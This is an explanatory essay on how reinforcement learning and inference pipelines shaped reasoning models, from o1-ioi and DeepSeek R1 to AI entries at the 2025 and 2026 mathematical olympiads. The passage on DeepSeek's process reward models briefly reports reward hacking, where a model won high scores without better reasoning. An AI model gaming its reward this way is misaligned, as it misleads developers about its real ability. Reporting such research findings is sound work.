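Training strongly reinforces a correct answer when most of the others are wrong. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so a problem far beyond its ability does not contribute to training until one answer happens to be right.

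All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning reinforces the bad reasoning too. Two further terms limit how much the model changes. One stops rewarding an output once it has become 1 + ε times as likely as it was when the model produced it, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives an ε of 10. The other penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

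### o1 and the informatics olympiad

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, changed what people expected from this training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares it with GPT-4o in simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. GPT-4o was rated 808, in the 11th percentile of competitors. The preview of o1 reached 1258, and the full version reached 1673, in the 89th percentile. Accuracy on competition mathematics kept rising as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning, and also as the model used more for each answer. Developers could therefore improve reasoning by increasing either one, without a bigger model or a new pipeline.

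OpenAI still built a pipeline for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It trained o1 further on programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. Each olympiad problem has several subtasks that earn points separately, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The pipeline worked like this:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and sample 10,000 programs for each one.
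2. Have the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether those inputs are valid. Keep an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it.
3. Run the sampled programs on 256 such inputs and group together those that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups with a learned score and with penalties for failed tests, using weights tuned on earlier olympiads.
5. Submit programs from the best groups, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

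OpenAI later tested o3, a successor trained with much more reinforcement learning, on the same six problems. For each problem, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs from a single prompt and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

| System | How it chose programs | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
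| o1-ioi | Full pipeline | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection needed | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation spent | 50 | 395.64 |

The pipeline added 57 points to o1-ioi's score, and the better model added far more. On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without any selection strategy and 2214 with the full one, while o3 reached 2724. Discarding programs that failed the public tests accounted for 285 of the 407 points the full strategy added. Most of the benefit on Codeforces therefore came from testing the programs, not from the more elaborate design around the tests.

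o3 had also learned some of what the pipeline did. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. In one example, it tested every string length from 1 to 4. OpenAI describes this as a partial version of the strategy that people had designed for o1-ioi.

This comparison is the nearest thing to a direct test of the bitter lesson on reasoning pipelines. A better model without the pipeline beat a weaker model with it, so the pipeline was a poor substitute for more training. However, the paper gives scores for o1-ioi with and without the pipeline but no score for o3 with it, so the pipeline might still have improved o3's performance.

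o1-ioi also competed live and had ten hours, while OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, using a version with newer training data. That data ended before the contest, and OpenAI searched for leaked problems and found none. o3 drew far fewer samples, but the paper doesn't report how long its chains of thought were, so its total inference compute could have been higher or lower. o3 did have one hand-written rule, to prefer the samples that took the most computation. That rule takes one line of code and contains no knowledge of olympiad problems.

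Pipelines for this contest have not disappeared. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and an inference pipeline specialised for the 2026 olympiad. The developers used the 2025 contest to choose between designs, and their system repeatedly refines its programs at inference time. People who want the best possible result on the next contest evidently still find such pipelines worth building, even though a newer model reached a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems without the 2024 pipeline.

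### What DeepSeek dropped and what it kept

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published many more about R1-Zero. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a selective US mathematics exam for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over the same period, the model's answers grew longer and it stopped more often to reconsider a step. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the passages where it reconsidered.

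R1, the more polished model that followed, used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems from a 2024 competition set and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the set with an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and taking a vote among 16 of its answers hardly helped, though this used more tokens in total than R1. DeepSeek attributes this to the fact that separate samples cannot build on one another, whereas a model can correct earlier steps within a long chain of thought. The two models also had different pre-training, which must explain part of the gap, so R1-Zero's improvement over its own starting point is cleaner evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning.

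DeepSeek tried two of the structures from the early 2020s and gave them up. Process reward models, which score each step, had three problems:

- It was hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It was hard to tell whether a step was correct. Automatic labels could be unreliable, and human labels would not scale.
- The model learned to exploit the reward model, getting high scores without better reasoning. This is called reward hacking, and preventing it meant retraining the reward model, which took more computation and complicated the process.

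DeepSeek found such models good at choosing among finished answers and at guiding a search, but the benefit in its large-scale training was too small to justify the added computation.

The other structure DeepSeek abandoned was a tree search like AlphaGo's. Possible continuations multiply far faster in text than in Go, so DeepSeek capped how far each branch could extend, which tended to trap the search in mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer was, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train one accurate enough for the system to keep improving. DeepSeek warned that these failures don't prove that either approach is unworkable.

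Some evidence since then favours step rewards under special conditions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that rewarding correct steps reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy on complex problems. But they generated every problem from a known network of calculations, so a program could identify each step and check its value, which removed the first two of DeepSeek's problems. Their models also had only 100 million parameters. Tree search has also worked under special conditions. AlphaProof used it successfully in Lean, where each tactic is a well-defined step that Lean can check. Neither result overturns what DeepSeek found for reasoning in ordinary language.

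R1 involved more human design than R1-Zero, whose answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, rewarded it for keeping to one language, and alternated further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of this design concerned how the model should present its work and respond to people. The language reward slightly reduced accuracy. Overall, the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, since the automatic reward had already produced most of the improvement in competition mathematics. The Codeforces rating rose much more, from 1444 to 2029, as did scores on tests of following instructions.

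R1 still benefited from inference methods that use no task-specific knowledge. Majority voting over its answers raised its AIME accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%.

### Ring-Zero's claim about scale

In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and their long answers became repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. DeepSeek later got good results with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, so size was not the only factor. Still, the early failures suggest that small models may need help that large models don't.

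*Ring-Zero* connects this to the bitter lesson, because its one-trillion-parameter model did not need the hand-designed reward that its 104-billion-parameter model needed. The larger model would number its steps, substitute a result back into the original equation, or solve a problem in two ways and compare the answers. The paper likens solving a problem in two ways to a Tree of Thoughts search inside a single answer.

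The larger model did better, solving 89.06% of the 2024 AIME after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one solved 71.72% after 5,200. Both models use only some of their parameters for each token, 63 billion in the larger and 7.4 billion in the smaller, so the larger one also used much more computation per token.

The evidence about the hand-designed reward is much weaker. It is a single sentence, and the paper doesn't compare the smaller model with and without the reward. The paper also describes the two models' training configurations as identical, which is hard to reconcile with an extra reward for only one of them, unless that reward was used in a separate run. The selected examples of self-checking don't show how often each model does it. A proper test would train models of several sizes, each with and without the reward, and count self-checks as well as correct answers.

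Even the larger model's training contained a good deal of human design:

| Stage | What people designed |
|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning | Rewards for correctness and for prescribed tags, and a length limit that doubled every 800 steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Self-distillation | Keep the shortest correct answer, have the model remove redundant parts, and train the original model on the result |
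| Second reinforcement learning | A new formula that no longer favours long answers |
| Third reinforcement learning | Three tiers of difficulty, each with its own length limit and instructions |

Some of this was essential. In tests on the smaller model, training collapsed without the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. With a looser rule about tags, the model filled its answers with garbled text and its reward stopped improving. The later stages also raised the larger model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME, from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after self-distillation and 92.5% after the second round of reinforcement learning.

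The length tiers reduced accuracy. In a setting with an extended context, even the highest tier scored 91.4% on the same exam after the third round, down from 93.2%. But the tiers also gave users a mode that solved 68.8% with an average of 2,353 tokens per answer, compared with 20,817 at the highest tier. A designer who wants to limit inference costs could reasonably accept the lower accuracy.

Unlike a four-stage prompt, these stages don't specify how to solve a mathematics problem, but they can still shape the model's reasoning. People had set a length limit, and because an unfinished answer earned nothing, the model learned to sometimes break off a careful argument and guess as it neared that limit. *Ring-Zero* is reasonable evidence that scale can make some instructions about reasoning unnecessary, but it offers little support for the claim that training no longer needs designers.

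### From checking answers to training on checks

Best-of-N uses a verifier to check the model's answers to each user's question. Reinforcement learning still uses a verifier, but during training. In DeepSeek's training, rules compared mathematical answers with known solutions, and test cases checked programs. The trained model answers without either. *Ring-Zero* used rules at first, then a language model that compared each answer with a reference solution, because answers to the harder problems could take several forms.

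The trained model can attempt problems nobody has the answer to, using habits it learned on problems with known answers. But the user loses an independent check. A model that has learned to verify its work may still repeat a mistake when checking. o3 partly made up for this by running tests it had written itself, but those tests could also be wrong.

Verifier errors also do more harm in training than in best-of-N. A bad answer accepted in best-of-N reaches one user, but a verifier that repeatedly accepts bad answers in training makes the model more likely to produce that kind of answer everywhere. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning for this reason, and used them only in the last 400 steps of R1's second round of reinforcement learning. It believed the method could eventually solve any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, but that tasks such as writing,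 where reliable rewards are hard to construct, remained an open problem.

### Sharpening and new ability

An update like the one on the four sums can only reinforce something the model has already produced, which raises the question of whether the training creates new ability or just makes existing ability more dependable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, another name for coverage with k samples per problem.

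Researchers compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, as training continued, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

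An example with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average with one sample | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average with 256 samples | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models solved almost no AIME problems that the base models could not. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. By contrast, a small model distilled from R1's outputs scored higher than its base model at every k, which suggests that it had learned something new from R1.

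Their base models mostly had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they explicitly left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. Later studies found that it does under several conditions.

One condition is the difficulty of the training problems. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained small models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems of that length, where it was already nearly perfect. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. An answer counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses cannot explain the gain. They concluded that reinforcement learning adds ability at the edge of what a model can already do. This reconciles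 their result with that of Yue and colleagues, who tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily.

Training can move the edge of what a model can solve because accuracy compounds over the steps of a long solution. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. The training has only made each step more reliable, but the model now solves a problem it would almost never have solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view, that improving small, solvable parts lets a model construct long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

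However, models may need to see some examples of combining steps before reinforcement learning can improve that skill. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on problems in which each part needed the result of the one before. After reinforcement learning, models that had seen worked examples with two parts improved on problems with three to five parts, while models that could solve the individual parts but had seen no combined examples did not improve. The paper acknowledges that an earlier study found the opposite, so how much preparation a model needs is still uncertain.

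Another explanation for falling coverage is that standard training spends most of its effort in the wrong place. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, considered a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts. If that is its true success rate, it will solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts with near certainty:

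1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 and can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already favours, possibly at the expense of other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth pass over the data to the twentieth raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but reduced pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

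They also found that ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. "Unsolved" here means no success in 256 samples. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256, so some of these gains may be very rare abilities that became common. Such gains are still useful, but they are weaker evidence that training created new abilities.

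The dispute continued through 2026. *Ring-Zero* found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then stopped rising, while single-attempt accuracy kept improving. It interpreted this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise found that learning hard problems can extend the range of problems a model solves, but that the model may forget easier ones, which hides the gain. It also found that the model's internal representations barely changed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that training on arithmetic changed the model's final outputs but not how it internally represented errors.

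It is too strong to claim that reinforcement learning never adds ability, or that a model can teach itself from almost nothing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar emerging consensus that the training sharpens performance where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the model's limits.

The loss of coverage matters for pipelines even if the gain in accuracy is worth it. A system that draws hundreds of samples and has an exact verifier may do better with a model that tries many different approaches than with one that usually repeats the same one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems a model can no longer solve after training, though its experiments cover only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. Without an exact verifier, the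 base model's advantage is mostly theoretical, because voting and reward models often fail to pick out the rare correct answers.

### Whether language models follow the lesson

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what pre-training provides, then much of a reasoning model's ability comes from text that people wrote. Sutton regards this as a serious weakness. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models learn to imitate what people say, and that they have no goal in the outside world and no ground truth for judging whether an action was right. He accepted that they use massive computation, as the bitter lesson recommends, but said they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that can get more data from their own experience to overtake them.

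Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had described such systems earlier that year in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They proposed agents that learn from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards that would come from measurable effects in the world rather than a person's opinion of an output. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

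In his notes on the episode, which Podfriend reproduces, Patel put Sutton's argument in its strongest form: language models cannot learn on the job, so however much developers scale them, continual learning will require a new architecture, and an agent with that architecture will no longer need a separate training phase. Patel himself thought language models might still be the foundation for learning from experience.

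Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a related reply in October 2025. He agreed that language models are not a pure example of the bitter lesson, because they depend on a finite supply of human text. But he doubted that animals are a pure example either. A zebra can run within minutes or hours of birth, so evolution must have provided much of what it needs. Karpathy saw pre-training as a crude, practical substitute for evolution, which gives a system enough to start learning by other means.

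The experiments on reasoning models support the idea that reinforcement learning builds on a foundation from pre-training. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reinforce, and a model without pre-training would almost never solve an AIME problem by chance. Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on a smaller scale. Reinforcement learning failed to extend a model's skills to a new type of story problem when pre-training contained no examples of that type or only 0.1%, but succeeded when it contained 1%.

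The human material that R1-Zero starts from is useful but may eventually limit it. The original AlphaGo also started from human material and improved by trial and error, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. The equivalent of AlphaGo Zero for general reasoning is much less clear, because medicine and engineering have no simulator as complete as the rules of Go.

Sutton still defends his position. The Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which he founded with Javed, his former student, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so what an agent learns about it is only an approximation that needs constant updating. Sutton gives language models some credit, estimating that they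 represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Like ordinary language models, R1 and o3 are open to this criticism. They learned by trial and error, but people supplied the problems and the checks, and the learning stopped when training ended. AlphaProof came a little closer to what Sutton wants when it kept training on variations of each olympiad problem during the contest.

Sutton's criticism of language models also applies to hand-designed reasoning pipelines, which depend on the same human text and add human instructions. o3 outperformed o1-ioi's pipeline, but that result doesn't show whether language models themselves are a dead end. To support Sutton's larger prediction, an agent that learns mainly from its own experience would have to outperform one that started from human text, much as AlphaGo Zero outperformed earlier versions of AlphaGo that started from human games.

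## General models and proof systems at the mathematical olympiads of 2025 and 2026

Each July the International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems. In 2025 and 2026, general reasoning models, Lean provers and hand-designed pipelines all attempted them, so the contest serves as a natural experiment comparing systems with different amounts of built-in structure. A system released before the contest cannot have seen the solutions in training. But the systems do not all get the same computation, time or graders, and a difference in score can come from any of these.

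### Marking and time limits

As in 2024, contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours to write six proofs worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) includes a marking scale in its instructions for model graders. A complete and rigorous proof earns 7 points, and a sound argument with minor slips or small gaps earns 6. Substantial progress listed in the marking scheme earns 1. Only restating the problem generally earns 0.

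Some developers have submitted proofs to the olympiad's own graders, while others have had theirs graded by language models or by experts they chose themselves. A Lean proof doesn't need a grader, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem.

Language models can grade proofs too generously. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that officially entered the 2026 contest. The olympiad's graders gave it 30 points, while two sets of model judges gave it about 32. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders awarded only one point each. The gold-medal cutoff was 29, so a two-point error could change whether a system appears to have earned gold.

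### The same five problems in 2025

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points in 2024, after people translated the problems for them. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 with models that read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language. Both finished within the contestants' time limit, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

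OpenAI used an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a three-person team began the project a few months before the contest, and the model had no external aids. Former medallists marked the model's proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), while Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, was officially certified.

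Google gave Gemini a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach olympiad problems, according to a company announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. This task-specific help is a form of built-in structure, though AlphaGeometry had much more of it.

Two other systems worked in Lean. ByteDance's Seed-Prover builds a proof out of lemmas, which are smaller claims that it proves separately, and revises its work when Lean reports an error. ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover solved four problems and part of a fifth in three days, for an officially confirmed 30 points, and completed the fifth proof with further search. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines informal reasoning with a search for Lean proofs. Both systems had a separate solver for geometry.

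| System | Form of the proofs | Check on the proofs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | Ordinary language | Former medallists | 5 |
| Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary language | Olympiad graders | 5 |
| Seed-Prover | Lean | Lean, with an official score | 4 in three days, 5 later |
| Aristotle | Lean | Lean | 5 |

The general models did at least as well as the Lean systems and took less time than Seed-Prover. This is evidence that a system can write long proofs without exact checking at every step.

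The tie at five problems is weak evidence about which design was stronger, because the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad in May, so the five problems were within reach of all the leading systems. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, a system that could solve problems rated 45 would have scored the same as one that could solve only those rated up to 30.

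Epoch AI was more impressed by the models' reliability. The models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, even though no program can check a proof in ordinary language. However, Popular Science reported that the olympiad's organisers could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved.

### A fixed loop around Gemini 2.5 Pro

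Models that the public could use did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, found that they scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then put a fixed loop around three of these models without training them further:

1. The model writes a solution, following instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
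2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now with a verifier's prompt, goes through the proof and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. Optionally, it reviews this list and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

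With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loop solved five of the six problems. It solved five with Grok-4 and with GPT-5 too. Without the loop, MathArena had the models generate 32 solutions to each problem and choose one to submit:

| Model | Best of 32 | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Best of 32 is a fairly demanding baseline. According to Epoch AI, the model judged its own solutions in a knockout tournament, which took roughly 10 to 100 times as much computation as answering once. The loop therefore contributed something beyond extra sampling.

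The size of the gain is still uncertain. Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure as needed to get a correct solution, so the loop may have used far more computation than the baseline. Epoch AI also pointed out that nobody had independently verified the initial result with Gemini. In a later, more independent test, MathArena ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had published their code. The loop scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

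Part of the explanation is a limit on how long the model could think. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all in step 1. Step 2 gave it more tokens and let it continue from where it had stopped, whereas each of 32 separate attempts has to start from the beginning.

If that was the main benefit, the loop should help less once a model can reason for longer in a single call. The prompts contain hardly any mathematics. They describe a general procedure of writing, checking and correcting, so the loop looks more like a way to use inference compute than a set of human ideas about olympiad problems.

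Huang and Yang's use of five checks assumes that the verifier does not keep missing the same error. If it misses an error 30% of the time and the checks are independent, the error survives all five only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If the model has a blind spot for the error, it may survive those five checks and any others the harness adds.

### Training a model to check proofs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by checking its final answers, but this doesn't work for proofs because the question often states the conclusion. DeepSeek's November 2025 model, DeepSeekMath-V2, uses a trained verifier that reads the proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor faults and 0 if it has a fatal one.

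A verifier can give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. DeepSeek dealt with this by training a meta-verifier, which judges whether the verifier's criticisms are sound. The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work, and its reward has two parts:

reward = α × verifier's score for the proof + β × accuracy of the model's self-assessment

If α is 0.75 and β is 0.25, a model that writes a proof with a fatal error earns 0.25 if its answer reports the error and nothing if its answer calls the proof complete. It can earn more by finding and fixing the error before it answers. This training teaches the model some of Huang and Yang's procedure, much as o3 learned to test its own programs. DeepSeek still ran a search with many proofs and checks when it tested the model, and reported a gold-level score on the 2025 olympiad problems.

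NVIDIA built its 2026 entry on the same approach, and Moshkov and colleagues published enough detail to show how much compute the search used and how often the checkers were wrong. The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters: the general release, one fine-tuned on proofs, and one trained further by reinforcement learning. Moshkov and colleagues dropped the reward for self-assessment, in effect setting β to 0.

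In the first round, the three versions wrote 384 proofs of each problem, using eight prompts that suggested strategies such as starting with lemmas or looking for a counterexample. The two specialised versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. Otherwise it sent the most promising proofs back for revision with the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds.

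The entry earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Finding the six submitted proofs took about 707 million tokens and 1,464 hours of computation on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. The researchers let the system continue past the deadline, and after more than eight hours it produced a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 points.

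Moshkov and colleagues also tested different panels of judges on 300 difficult proofs, treating the marks of three other companies' models as correct:

| Panel | Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | All 8 judgements | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuned version | All 8 judgements | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialised versions | All 16 judgements | 1.1% | 81.3% |
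| Both specialised versions | At least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The panel rejects four out of five correct proofs, but those proofs stay in the pool and can still be revised or submitted. Accepting a wrong proof is a more serious error because it ends the search for that problem.

Even the strictest panel accepted one flawed proof. The outside models gave it 0 points because it relied on a symmetry that did not exist. All three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks eight times out of eight, so repeated checks by closely related models are far from independent.

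In development tests on 30 problems worth 210 points, the reinforcement-learning version scored 135 with 128 first-round attempts per problem. Doubling the attempts raised the score only to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version instead, which used about the same number of extra tokens, raised it to 159, because that version could solve problems the other could not. The most useful variety therefore came from differences in how the models had been trained. More elaborate rules for choosing and combining proofs did not improve the final result, so the team left them out.

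### Perfect scores in 2026

By July 2026 several systems had solved all six problems. RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, announced a score of 42 points for dots-note-3.0, which worked in a loop of reasoning, code and self-review. According to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), the model was the lightest of its family. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia the same week, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

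RedNote said it had submitted its solutions to the olympiad's organisers for marking and that the rules prohibited human intervention. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to answer by a deadline. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42.

The same report describes an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the problems to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and to the prover from the start-up Axiom Math, and wrote on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42.

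AxiomProver has the most structure of the four systems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* calls it a "multi-agent ensemble theorem prover" for Lean. In December 2025, AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the Putnam competition, eight of them within the exam time. One proof took 165 minutes and 8 million tokens, and contained 1,333 lines and 78 theorems.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 each olympiad problem with no harness and no tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model wrote four independent solutions to every problem, and that a panel of three language models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 points. The experts' marking was unofficial, but it is stronger evidence than the model panel's judgment alone.

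| System | Structure around the model | Marking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 | Loop of reasoning, code and self-review | Official, according to RedNote | 42 |
| AxiomProver | Several agents and Lean | Reported by Das | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | Human experts and models | 42 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Three versions that solve, judge and revise | Official | 30 |

Opus 5's result is the clearest evidence here for the bitter lesson. In 2026 it solved six problems without a hand-designed loop, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed to solve five in 2025. Opus 5 could also do much more work on each solution, because Anthropic allowed it up to 256,000 tokens, nearly eight times Gemini's reasoning limit.

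Six solutions at that limit total about 1.5 million tokens, while NVIDIA's system used 707 million to find its six. Opus 5 did not necessarily use less computation overall, because larger models need more computation per token, and Anthropic does not publish the size of Opus 5 or the computation used to train it. NVIDIA may have used computation during the contest where another developer had used it earlier, in training.

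Unofficial scores can also differ for the same model. The software company Cline gave eight models only a tool for submitting an answer, had other models mark the proofs, and kept the best score on each problem from several attempts. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41, but Kimi K3 scored 35, seven points below the result Das reported. The small DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 in runs that cost 12 cents, although that price excludes the unsuccessful attempts.

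### Gains from a harness below a perfect score

A harness cannot improve a perfect score, so weaker models are more informative about how much a harness helps. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the 2026 problems, each in both its developer's coding agent and their own harness, AutoFyn.

AutoFyn works in rounds, each a new session that starts with notes from earlier rounds. In each round, separate agents plan, write and review possible proofs. The harness then tries to refute them, for example by searching small cases for a counterexample or checking the algebra with a program, though a proof that passes these checks may still be wrong.

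| Model | Developer's coding agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |

AutoFyn's gain falls from 11.3 points for the weakest model to nothing for the strongest. Much of this decline comes from the limit on the score, although it looks like the pattern the bitter lesson predicts. None of the three weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs, so their practical maximum was about 35 points. AutoFyn recovered 79% of the points GLM 5.2 had been missing relative to that maximum, 54% for Sonnet 5 and 96% for Opus 4.8, which is not a steady decline with model strength.

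Problem 3 is better evidence for the importance of the model. The harness made the weaker models much more reliable on problems they could sometimes solve, but it never enabled them to solve Problem 3, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 solved.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. The harnesses differed in running time, tools and number of agents, so the gains may come from extra computation as much as from AutoFyn's design. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 42 in Cline's test with almost no harness, though Cline kept the model's best attempts.

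The designs still perform differently when the problems are harder or the budgets smaller. *h1* (2026), whose subtitle includes "a taste of the bitter lesson", compared two harnesses for proving Putnam problems in Lean. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and a budget of $20, the paper's own harness, h1, solved 69 problems and a rival solved 18. The rival made the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 let it work in small steps and look things up in Lean's library. Of the rival's attempts that failed to compile, 42.2% failed because of an invalid library import, which h1 makes impossible.

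That is a large advantage for hand-designed code, yet *h1* presents it as consistent with Sutton's argument. Its harness gives the model a reliable way to use Lean and lets it keep working as the budget grows, but contains no advice on how to prove anything. In terms of the crossing lines, this structure is meant to maintain or raise the slope.

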